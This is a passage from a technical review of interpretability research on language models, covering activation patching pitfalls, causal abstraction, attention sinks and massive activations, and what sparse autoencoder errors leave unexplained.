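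A model stores facts in its weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, whereas tracing changes activations. A more direct test of where a fact is stored might be to patch the weights. Researchers could train two copies of a model on text that differs in a single fact, then swap one layer at a time between the copies and see which swaps transfer the fact.

### How the method shapes the map

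Even if a trace only maps where information passes, the map depends on how researchers corrupt the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of facts, replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The effect of the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects, and across various settings it was two to five times lower. Meng and colleagues had found that their results held for different kinds of noise, but that finding doesn't cover swapped subjects.

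Noise can put a model in states that never occur in normal use. On the name task, the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small normally give 58 percent of their attention to the correct name. If researchers swap one name for the other, the heads behave as usual with the names' roles reversed. With noise, the heads gave 26 percent of their attention to one name and 21 percent to the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers then recovered about half of the model's performance, compared with all of it after a swap.

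Swapping also has a limitation, because it can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two subjects. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, and swapping one for the other leaves everything they share intact. Some of the extra peak under noise may come from parts that recognise any landmark. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps but don't dismiss the results from noise, and on some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with swaps.

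The measure of success matters too. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the total effect at its middle tokens:

| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped for a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In the bottom right case, the middle tokens mattered more than the last token, which the storage hypothesis depends on. Measuring effects by probability can also miss parts of the model that work against the answer. On the name task, the correct name had a probability of only 3 percent after a swap, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and the measure missed one of the two negative name movers.

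Restoring several layers together can exaggerate a peak. For windows of three, five and ten MLPs, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects. The layers may interact, but such an excess can also arise because probability is not linear in the logits. Suppose the wrong one of two possible answers leads by 4 logits, and restoring either of two layers adds 2 logits to the right answer. Restoring one layer raises the right answer's probability from 2 to 12 percent, while restoring both raises it to 50 percent. The joint gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, although the layers' contributions to the logits simply add up. Vig and colleagues had found no such excess for attention heads, whose joint effect differed from the sum by at most 11.3 percent.

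Causal tracing patches clean states into a corrupted run, which is called denoising, while noising patches corrupted states into a clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising shows which are necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text according to human preferences, uses the same labels. Either copy of x is sufficient in the OR network and neither is necessary, but if a network multiplies two copies, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

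A part is "sufficient" here only in combination with everything the corruption left unchanged. Tracing corrupts only the subject, so a part that responds only to "is in downtown" has the same value in every run, and restoring it has no effect. The model may still depend on that part, as the four-unit network depends on B.

### Patching a direction can open an unused route

Information in a model often lies along a direction that combines many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. If d is a direction of length 1, h is the current activation and h′ is the activation on another input, the patched activation is

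h + ((h′ − h) · d) d

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their example is a network with three hidden units that reports its input x. The hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. So h₃ does the work, h₁ is an unused copy like unit C, and h₂ could affect the output but never varies. Suppose the current input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5:

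| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch raises the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5 but keeps their difference at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The patch therefore changes h₂ as well as the unused copy, and the change in h₂ changes the output. The result looks just like a successful patch of h₃, although the network never sends x through h₂.

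Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They searched the layer 8 MLP for the direction that best controlled the name task, although earlier work had found no significant role for that MLP. Patching the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction was 13.5 percent, and patching the whole MLP slightly improved performance. They could even find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 140.7 percent for the direction, 127.5 percent without its ignored part and 123.6 percent for the whole stream. (Above 100 percent, the model favours the wrong name on average.)

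### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the search method behind these experiments, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a direction a network uses will usually overlap with directions that later weights ignore, so removing the ignored part can make a good direction look bad. Their example is h₃, whose direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2) without its ignored part. They calculate that patching along the new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

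However, that calculation uses a direction shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives the full 5, so h₃ passes the check. (Rescaling removes the discrepancy in this example, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would enlarge it.) The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the network's single output. The example is too small to show whether the check works.

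Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently removes half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. I find the result with random weights more informative than either number, because a search that succeeds in an MLP that has learned nothing can't show what a trained MLP does.

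The two groups agree that "used" and "unused" depend partly on the choice of axes. The three-unit network could equally be computing x − x + x, with two signals that cancel. If layer 8 contained such a pair, patching the whole MLP would have no effect even though the model used both signals. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their evidence suggests that almost any MLP between two communicating parts would then have to contain one.

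### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

Makelov and colleagues also found that patching certain directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs changed factual answers, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that later weights map to zero, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

They then showed that ROME's edits closely resemble interventions on a single direction. An edit adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by how strongly the activation matches the subject. This requires only activity that identifies the subject, so an edit can work by connecting an unused copy, like unit C, to the output. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers with little trace of them. It also means a successful edit is not evidence that the layer held the fact beforehand.

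Later editing methods still relied on the original finding. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) names three successors to ROME that assume early and middle MLPs recall facts about a subject, and traces its own two-layer model before deciding which layer to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer. The evidence supports only the claim that middle MLPs often help produce the information needed for the answer while a model processes the subject. Traces of larger models, with up to 20 billion parameters, show a similar pattern. Researchers still haven't settled whether the weights of those MLPs hold the fact, alone or with many others.

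### Matching a network to an algorithm

Finding where information passes through a model doesn't reveal what the model does with it. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by checking whether the model's internal states correspond to the algorithm's variables.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of shapes and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. If only the first pair matches, the answer is "no". Researchers then replace the first variable's value with its value from an input where the first pair doesn't match, which changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". They make the same swap in the network, replacing the states that are thought to represent that variable with those from the other input, and check whether the network's answer also changes to "yes".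 Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

To do this, researchers need a map between activations and variables. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, so that each variable corresponds to a set of directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, almost any network matches any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the network can produce every answer.

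The map can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can sort the activations by whether the first pair matches, even if the network never compares the shapes. To change the variable, the map can output an activation that the rest of the network happens to turn into the required answer. Hewitt and Liang's large probe memorised random tags in much the same way.

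Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach 100 percent accuracy on the name task in language models with random, untrained weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task. Using only linear maps prevents this, but would miss any information that networks may encode nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

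They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. Researchers could therefore compare the complexity of the maps that trained and untrained networks need, much as control tasks compare real labels with random ones. A large gap would be evidence that training had produced something like the algorithm, though it wouldn't rule out other algorithms that fit equally well.

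Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, approach that last problem differently. They agree that matching an algorithm is necessary but doesn't prove that the network uses it, and instead test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without specifying which. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the network's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other on the name task, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the families solve the task differently.

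This avoids choosing an algorithm in advance, but it still assumes linearity, because it measures resemblance by how well a linear map turns one network's states into the other's. For the name task, Sun and Toneva also relied on published circuits to decide which parts were safe to alter. If those circuits leave out parts that matter, as the backup heads suggest they can, some of the variants may not use the same algorithm as the original.

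## Attention sinks and very large activations: support inside a transformer

Patching and causal tracing can only find activity that differs between inputs, but some of the most conspicuous activity in a language model hardly varies. In many attention heads, most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, which may be just a start marker. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of the heads in Llama and other widely used models.

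The residual stream at sink tokens usually also contains a handful of numbers that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described these in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. When Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, processes a short sentence, the residual stream after a middle layer contains about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. Up to four of them are in the hundreds or thousands, and the largest is about 2,600. These massive activations always occupy the same two coordinates of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

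### Why a head needs somewhere to attend

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector from the current token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token so far. The dot product of the query with token j's key gives a score s(j), and softmax turns the scores into weights:

α(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k))

The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. Because the weights sum to one, a head can't give every token zero weight. Suppose a head is useful only when the current token is an apostrophe, and the current token is something else. If ten earlier tokens all score 0, the head adds the average of their values to the residual stream, where it may interfere with other signals. But if the first token scores 7 instead, it gets 99 percent of the weight, and if its value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

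*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes one such head, which Barbero and colleagues found in Google's Gemma 7B. It responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another head, in Llama 2 7B, attends to many different tokens in computer code but to the first token in Wikipedia text.

Ran-Milo also proved that some tasks require a sink. In his task, one token in each sequence is a trigger. The network must output the average of the tokens from the second through the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. A single layer of softmax attention can do this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger.

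The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the layer gives noticeable attention to an ordinary token at a position where the output must be zero. That token's value must then be close to zero, because the output must also be zero in the shortest sequences, where no other values can cancel it. But the layer uses the same values at the trigger, where it must output an average that includes the token, and it can't do that if the token's value is close to zero. Only the first token avoids this conflict, because the average leaves it out. For networks with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink at one or more positions in at least one layer.

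The requirement arises because the attention weights must sum to one. Ran-Milo showed that a layer can solve the task with no attention on the first token if it uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to a fixed total. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one, and no sinks emerged.

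### How a model builds its sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations, which it calls spikes, produce sinks in Llama and Qwen models. The paper counts each layer's attention and MLP as separate blocks, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks.

In that model, the spike comes from block 4, an early MLP. In the affected coordinates, this block's output is roughly

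λ (s · h)²

where h is the block's input, s is a fixed direction of length 1, and λ is very large. For most tokens, h has almost nothing in common with s, so the output is small. If h lies along s, squaring and multiplying by λ makes the output enormous. The affected coordinates share almost the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token almost always triggers the spike because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear function to it in every text, and this function turns its vector towards s. In each of seven models, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks also trigger the spike because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

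The residual stream then carries the spike through the middle of the network, where each block typically adds 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates. Before each block, the model rescales the vector h, which has d coordinates, to

√d × h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is its length. Suppose h has 4,096 coordinates, with spikes of 2,600 and −1,500 and a value of 0.2 everywhere else. Its length is about 3,002, so rescaling turns the spikes into 55 and −32 and every other coordinate into 0.004. Without the spikes, each of those other coordinates would have become 1. The spikes have almost erased whatever the vector represented about its own token, and what remains is nearly the same in every text.

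A nearly constant vector gives each head a nearly constant key. In heads that form sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens, so the sink gets the highest score. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is much shorter than average, and that its high scores come from its direction. Near the end of Llama 2 7B, block 62 adds values of about the same size as the massive activations but with the opposite sign, which cancels them before the model makes its prediction.

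In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which adds no marker to the start of a text. Its first-token vectors still became nearly identical across different inputs once the spike had appeared, so a shared starting marker isn't the only reason the vector is constant.

### Zero and the average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by overwriting them once, in the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They also measured average accuracy on five multiple-choice question sets, where guessing would score about 40 percent.

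| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting at most four massive activations to zero reduced the smaller model to guessing, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their averages changed almost nothing, even though the averages came from a different collection of text. Unit B produced the same pattern in the four-unit network. This pattern makes massive activations one of the clearest examples of support in a real model.

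Setting these activations to zero moves them far outside their usual range. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is about 18 standard deviations from the mean. In the 13B model, it is nearly 90 standard deviations from the mean. In the example above, removing both spikes would also make every other coordinate about 235 times larger after rescaling, so later layers would receive a vector at the first position unlike any they received there in training.

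Ranking activations by the damage from zeroing them would put these four near the top for almost any task, including grammar, geography and arithmetic. A circuit found by mean ablation would not include them but would still depend on them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations are constants that don't depend on the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which applies the same interventions to a wider range of models, interprets unchanged perplexity the same way. But unchanged perplexity shows only that the model doesn't need the variation. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B varies by about 5 percent, and that variation could carry some information about the text that later layers don't use. If the two spikes that dominate a vector both grow by 5 percent, the vector hardly changes after rescaling, so rescaling would remove most of the variation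 that the spikes have in common.

A network normally stores a constant it needs in its parameters, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Standard attention has no parameter for a default place to attend, and massive activations appear to serve this purpose. To test this, Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which each head had an extra key and value that belonged to no token and that training could set directly. This version performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. Adding an extra token at the start of every text did not remove them. Sun, Chen and colleagues used small models and did not test whether the result holds at larger scales.

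### Removing spikes and sinks separately

Spikes and sinks usually occur together, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one without the other. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing the design or the training each time. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of heads that form a sink at the first token.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
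|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also rescale each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squash each coordinate separately instead of rescaling the vector | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate each head, depending on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate each head by a fixed amount | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

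The changes in the second and third rows suppress the spikes but keep the sinks. Rescaling a block's output stops it from adding a huge value, and squashing each coordinate separately prevents a few large ones from erasing the rest. Models trained with these changes still learned to use the first token as a sink by some other means. The change in the fourth row greatly reduces the number of sinks but makes the spikes ten times as large. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these cases. It rose to 10.6 when the researchers trained only on positions 2,048 to 4,096, but was 10.0 when they extended the range to 6,144. Both models had few sinks.

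A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. If the model computes that number from the current vector, it can reduce the head's output directly, and both sinks and spikes largely disappear. Gates that are fixed or depend only on the token's position have little effect on sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks themselves act as gates that depend on the input.

A sink therefore combines support with computation. The vector at the first token is nearly constant, so it is support. The amount of attention a head sends there varies with the text, which changes how much of the head's output later layers receive. In the apostrophe head, this attention weight carries information about whether there is an apostrophe. Replacing the sink's vector with its average should do no harm, but fixing the attention weight at its average would leave the head partly on all the time.

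### Can engineers prune sink heads?

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, regard sink heads as dumping grounds for attention that a model doesn't need. Removing any single head with a strong sink barely changed three models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. They then removed many heads at once, starting with those that gave the most attention to the first token. Removing an eighth of the heads lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests only from 64.9 to 64.3 percent.

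However, its accuracy fell from 86.1 to 31.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 75.0 to 54.3 percent on a programming test. Gemma-3-12B lost much less on GSM8K, falling from 71.5 to 66.7 percent. Two standard pruning methods reduced GSM8K accuracy even more in both models. Attention to the first token is therefore a useful guide to which heads to prune, but it is weaker evidence that those heads do nothing.

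Sok and colleagues measured attention to the first token on MMLU questions, just before the model answered. A head that attends mostly to the first token at that point may be active when the model works through a calculation, just as the head in Llama 2 7B is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Alternatively, pruning may cause small errors everywhere, which add up over a long written solution but rarely change a multiple-choice answer. Measuring the same heads' attention during arithmetic would help distinguish the two explanations.

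Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, also doubt that sink heads are redundant. They removed heads one at a time from a model that processes video, audio and text. Removing one head that gave 76 percent of its attention to the sink raised overall performance on a test of audiovisual hallucination by 1.4 percent, while removing another that gave 78 percent lowered it by 3.9 percent. They picked these examples from tests of many heads, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, the amount of attention a head gives to the sink doesn't determine what the head contributes.

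Removing the sink token is also different from removing the heads that attend to it. Sok and colleagues note that omitting the starting marker can substantially harm a model trained with it, even though the same model can lose many of its sink heads with little effect on its performance.

### A guard against mixing

Attention makes tokens' vectors more alike because it adds information from some tokens to others. Suppose two tokens are each represented by one number, and every layer replaces each number with 90 percent of itself plus 10 percent of the other. The difference between them shrinks by a fifth in each layer, so less than a thousandth of it is left after 32 layers. If each layer mixed in only 1 percent, about half the difference would remain. Real layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a deep network might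 benefit from heads that mostly attend to a token that contributes nothing.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. When the researchers removed the sink token's value vector, sinks returned without any massive activations. This fits the idea that massive activations help make attending to the sink harmless.

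*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) locates the limit on mixing in a model's middle layers. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, sinks and massive activations appeared together in these layers, while earlier layers mixed information broadly.

The models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained only on later positions are a problem for this view. Every prediction they were trained on had at least a thousand earlier tokens to mix in. They had few sinks and no gates, yet most of them predicted text as well as the standard model. Sinks may reduce mixing, but a model can evidently keep its tokens distinct without many of them.

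### Silent sinks and sinks that broadcast

If a sink's value is zero, a head that attends to it adds nothing. If the value is constant but not zero, the head adds the same vector at many positions, like a bias term. Researchers disagree about which case applies. Gu and colleagues think sinks absorb spare attention without contributing to the output. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that sink tokens in Llama 2 7B add nearly the same vector at every position. Yoo and colleagues argue that this shared vector helps organise the model's representations.

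Yoo and colleagues tested whether sinks matter by zeroing the largest coordinate of the sink's key, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 percent on one video benchmark and from 54.1 to 48.6 percent on another. But this doesn't establish that the shared vector matters, because the attention moved to other tokens, and the drop may have come from the unwanted information the model then received from them.

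Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, separated the two possibilities in vision transformers. Their first clue is the size of the sink's value. If a head sends at least a share 1 − ε of its attention to the sink, its output has length at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then the sink's value can be no longer than

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a head puts 99 percent of its attention on the sink, its output is no longer than 0.1, and no value is longer than 5, then the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.15. A head that outputs almost nothing while attending to a sink must therefore have a sink with a very small value. The researchers found many such sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers of one large model. They also found sinks, mostly in deeper layers, that had values of ordinary size and added nearly the same vector to every part of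 the image, which they called broadcast sinks.

They then intervened on both kinds and measured the change in the model's final representation of the image:

| Intervention | Silent sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | little change | large change |
| Use the head's average sink value, or one from another image | little change | much smaller change |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | large change | large change |
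| Block attention to the sink | large change | large change |

The broadcast sinks contribute mostly the same thing for every image, so they too are largely support. The silent sinks show a limit of zero ablation that massive activations don't. Blocking attention to a silent sink shows that the model relies on having it. But zeroing the sink's value does no harm, because the value is already near zero, so zero ablation alone would suggest that the sink is useless.

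Suppressing one kind of sink can create more of the other. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates, silent sinks disappeared, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The gates could replace silent sinks but not broadcast sinks. These results come from models in which every token can attend to every other, and language models may use the two kinds of sink differently.

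### Needed by the model or by the design

The sink in GPT-2 depends on parts that many other models lack. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position, averaged over most of the network. It was 56 percent in the intact model. Setting a constant term in the queries to zero reduced it to 25 percent, and replacing the first position vector with the second reduced it to 2 percent. Zeroing the three columns of key weights that respond to massive activations reduced it to 37 percent, while zeroing three random columns had no effect. Erasing the identity of the first token also had no effect, so the sink depends on the token's position rather than its identity.

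Each of these parts helps maintain GPT-2's sink. Other models that have no constant term in their queries, or that represent position differently, still form sinks. A search for GPT-2's circuit in one of those models would fail even though the model has a sink.

Massive activations and sinks themselves can likewise be dispensable in the design and indispensable in a trained model:

| | Removed from a trained model | Mostly absent throughout training |
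|---|---|---|
| Massive activations | perplexity rises from 5.47 to infinity in Llama 2 7B | perplexity of 10.0, compared with 10.1 |
| Attention sinks | accuracy falls from 65.8 to 61.3 percent on one video benchmark | perplexity of 10.1, compared with 10.1 |

The two columns test different things. Ablation shows what one trained model depends on, but only retraining can show whether a design requires it. During training, thousands of other weights adjust to the spike, including those that produce the sink's key and those that later cancel the spike. If researchers remove the spike after training, these weights stay fixed, whereas a finch's HVC gradually adjusts after losing Nif. A model trained without the spike learns weights that work without it.

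Ran-Milo's proof applies to any softmax attention network that solves his task, however it is trained, so it is about the design. But it assumes nearly perfect performance on an artificial task, in networks made only of attention layers. Predicting text may rarely require a head to output nothing at all, and a little unwanted output may do no harm. The models with softmax attention, few sinks and normal perplexity suggest this is true. They don't contradict the proof, but they make it unlikely that language modelling needs sinks on the usual scale.

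A trained model may not need its sinks at full strength either. Shi and colleagues weakened the sinks in Qwen3-4B by masking some of the coordinates that feed into attention. Without further training, the model's accuracy rose on all five benchmarks they report, but by less than one percentage point on each. They conclude that reducing the dominance of sinks works better than eliminating them.

The distinction is useful to engineers who want to get rid of massive activations, whose extreme values make it harder to store a model's activations in fewer bits. In an existing model, they can safely replace massive activations with constants but can't safely delete them. In a new model, they can prevent massive activations from forming by changing how the network rescales its vectors.

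## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained: noise or missed computation

Massive activations are easy to find, but most of the information in a language model is harder to isolate. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features.

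For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes a coefficient z(j) for every feature j. Most coefficients are zero and none is negative. It then multiplies each feature's direction d(j) by its coefficient, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector b:

x̂ = z(1)d(1) + … + z(m)d(m) + b

The reconstruction x̂ is never exact, so x = x̂ + e, where e is the error. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as the average of

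‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z(j)

The first term penalises error, and the second favours using few features. A version called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest coefficients. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates. Only 80 to 320 features were active at a time.

Sparse autoencoders are trained to copy a model's activations accurately, regardless of how the model uses them. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as DNA sequences or legal terms, but this doesn't show that the features are the model's computation or that the error is noise. Neuroscientists once treated some variation in brain activity as noise, and it turned out to follow the animal's movements.

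### What a high score can hide

Researchers usually report how much of the activations' variance an autoencoder explains. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, 100u and x, where u and x are independent coin tosses and later layers use only x. An autoencoder that copies the first coordinate and replaces the second with its average explains 99.99 percent of the variance but loses all the information that later layers use.

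Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar in real models. In middle layers, massive activations cause a single direction to account for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. Autoencoders reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If its share of the variance is w, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ (unexplained share of all variance) / (1 − w)

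In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of all variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the direction of the massive activations unexplained. Massive activations are mostly support, so the 99.96 percent figure mainly measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed support.

The same direction distorts rankings of features by how much damage their removal does. An autoencoder can build this direction from one feature, or from several whose other components cancel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0). Removing the first leaves (1, −1), so later layers receive a signal in the second coordinate that was absent from the original activation. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when removed had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four models,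 removing only the components outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage, which suggests that most of it occurred because those components no longer cancelled.

When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.

### Does the model use the error?

A more direct test replaces the activation x with the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ and lets the rest of the model run. Performance falls, so researchers have asked what the error, x − x̂, contains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map. Across autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector. A linear prediction of the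 error's squared length usually did better, explaining 70 to 95 percent.

Predictability alone can't show that the error matters. The autoencoder computes x̂ from x, so x determines the error completely. If the autoencoder left out noise in x, that noise would end up in the error, and a linear map could recover it perfectly. The result does show that autoencoders miss whole directions, which may or may not be useful to the model.

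Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into the part a linear map could predict and the remainder, and added each back to the reconstruction in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. Training sets b so that the error averages about zero, which makes leaving the error out similar to mean ablation. The performance lost by leaving it out suggests that the model uses variation in the error and doesn't just need a constant value to keep working.

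In earlier work, replacing an activation with its reconstruction hurt a model more than a random change of the same size, which made the error look stranger than it is. According to Engels and colleagues, the gap disappeared when later researchers replaced the random change with one along the difference between two real activations. Models seem to be more sensitive to realistic changes than to random ones.

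Larger autoencoders may not solve the problem. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, adding features while keeping the number active at once fixed left the nonlinear remainder about the same size. A new autoencoder trained on this remainder left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear part. The features learned from the remainder were also slightly harder to interpret.

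### Paths that begin at an error

Errors also appear in the attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025, which trace how a model reaches an answer to one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but use features to predict an MLP's output from its input. They replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with transcoder features and tested the result on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only half the time.

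To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt, because the errors differ for every input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

In the graph, each error is a node that influences later nodes but has no inputs. A path that begins at an error shows that something the transcoder missed affected the output, but not what it was or what caused it. These gaps compound over several steps. If a fifth of the influence on each node comes from errors, only about half of the influence on the output can be traced back through three steps, since 0.8³ is 0.51. In one published graph, features and tokens accounted for 80 percent of the inputs to important nodes, but only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced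 back to the prompt.

Sometimes errors hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, so it had evidently recognised the request. But nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features related to refusal came from.

The error can also jump during an experiment when the activation x barely changes. Suppose a TopK autoencoder has room for one more feature, and two candidates score 5.01 and 5.00. A slight change in x lowers the first score to 4.99, so the second feature replaces it. The reconstruction x̂ loses about 5 units of one direction and gains 5 of another. Since x̂ + e must equal x, which has hardly moved, the error e must jump by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction.

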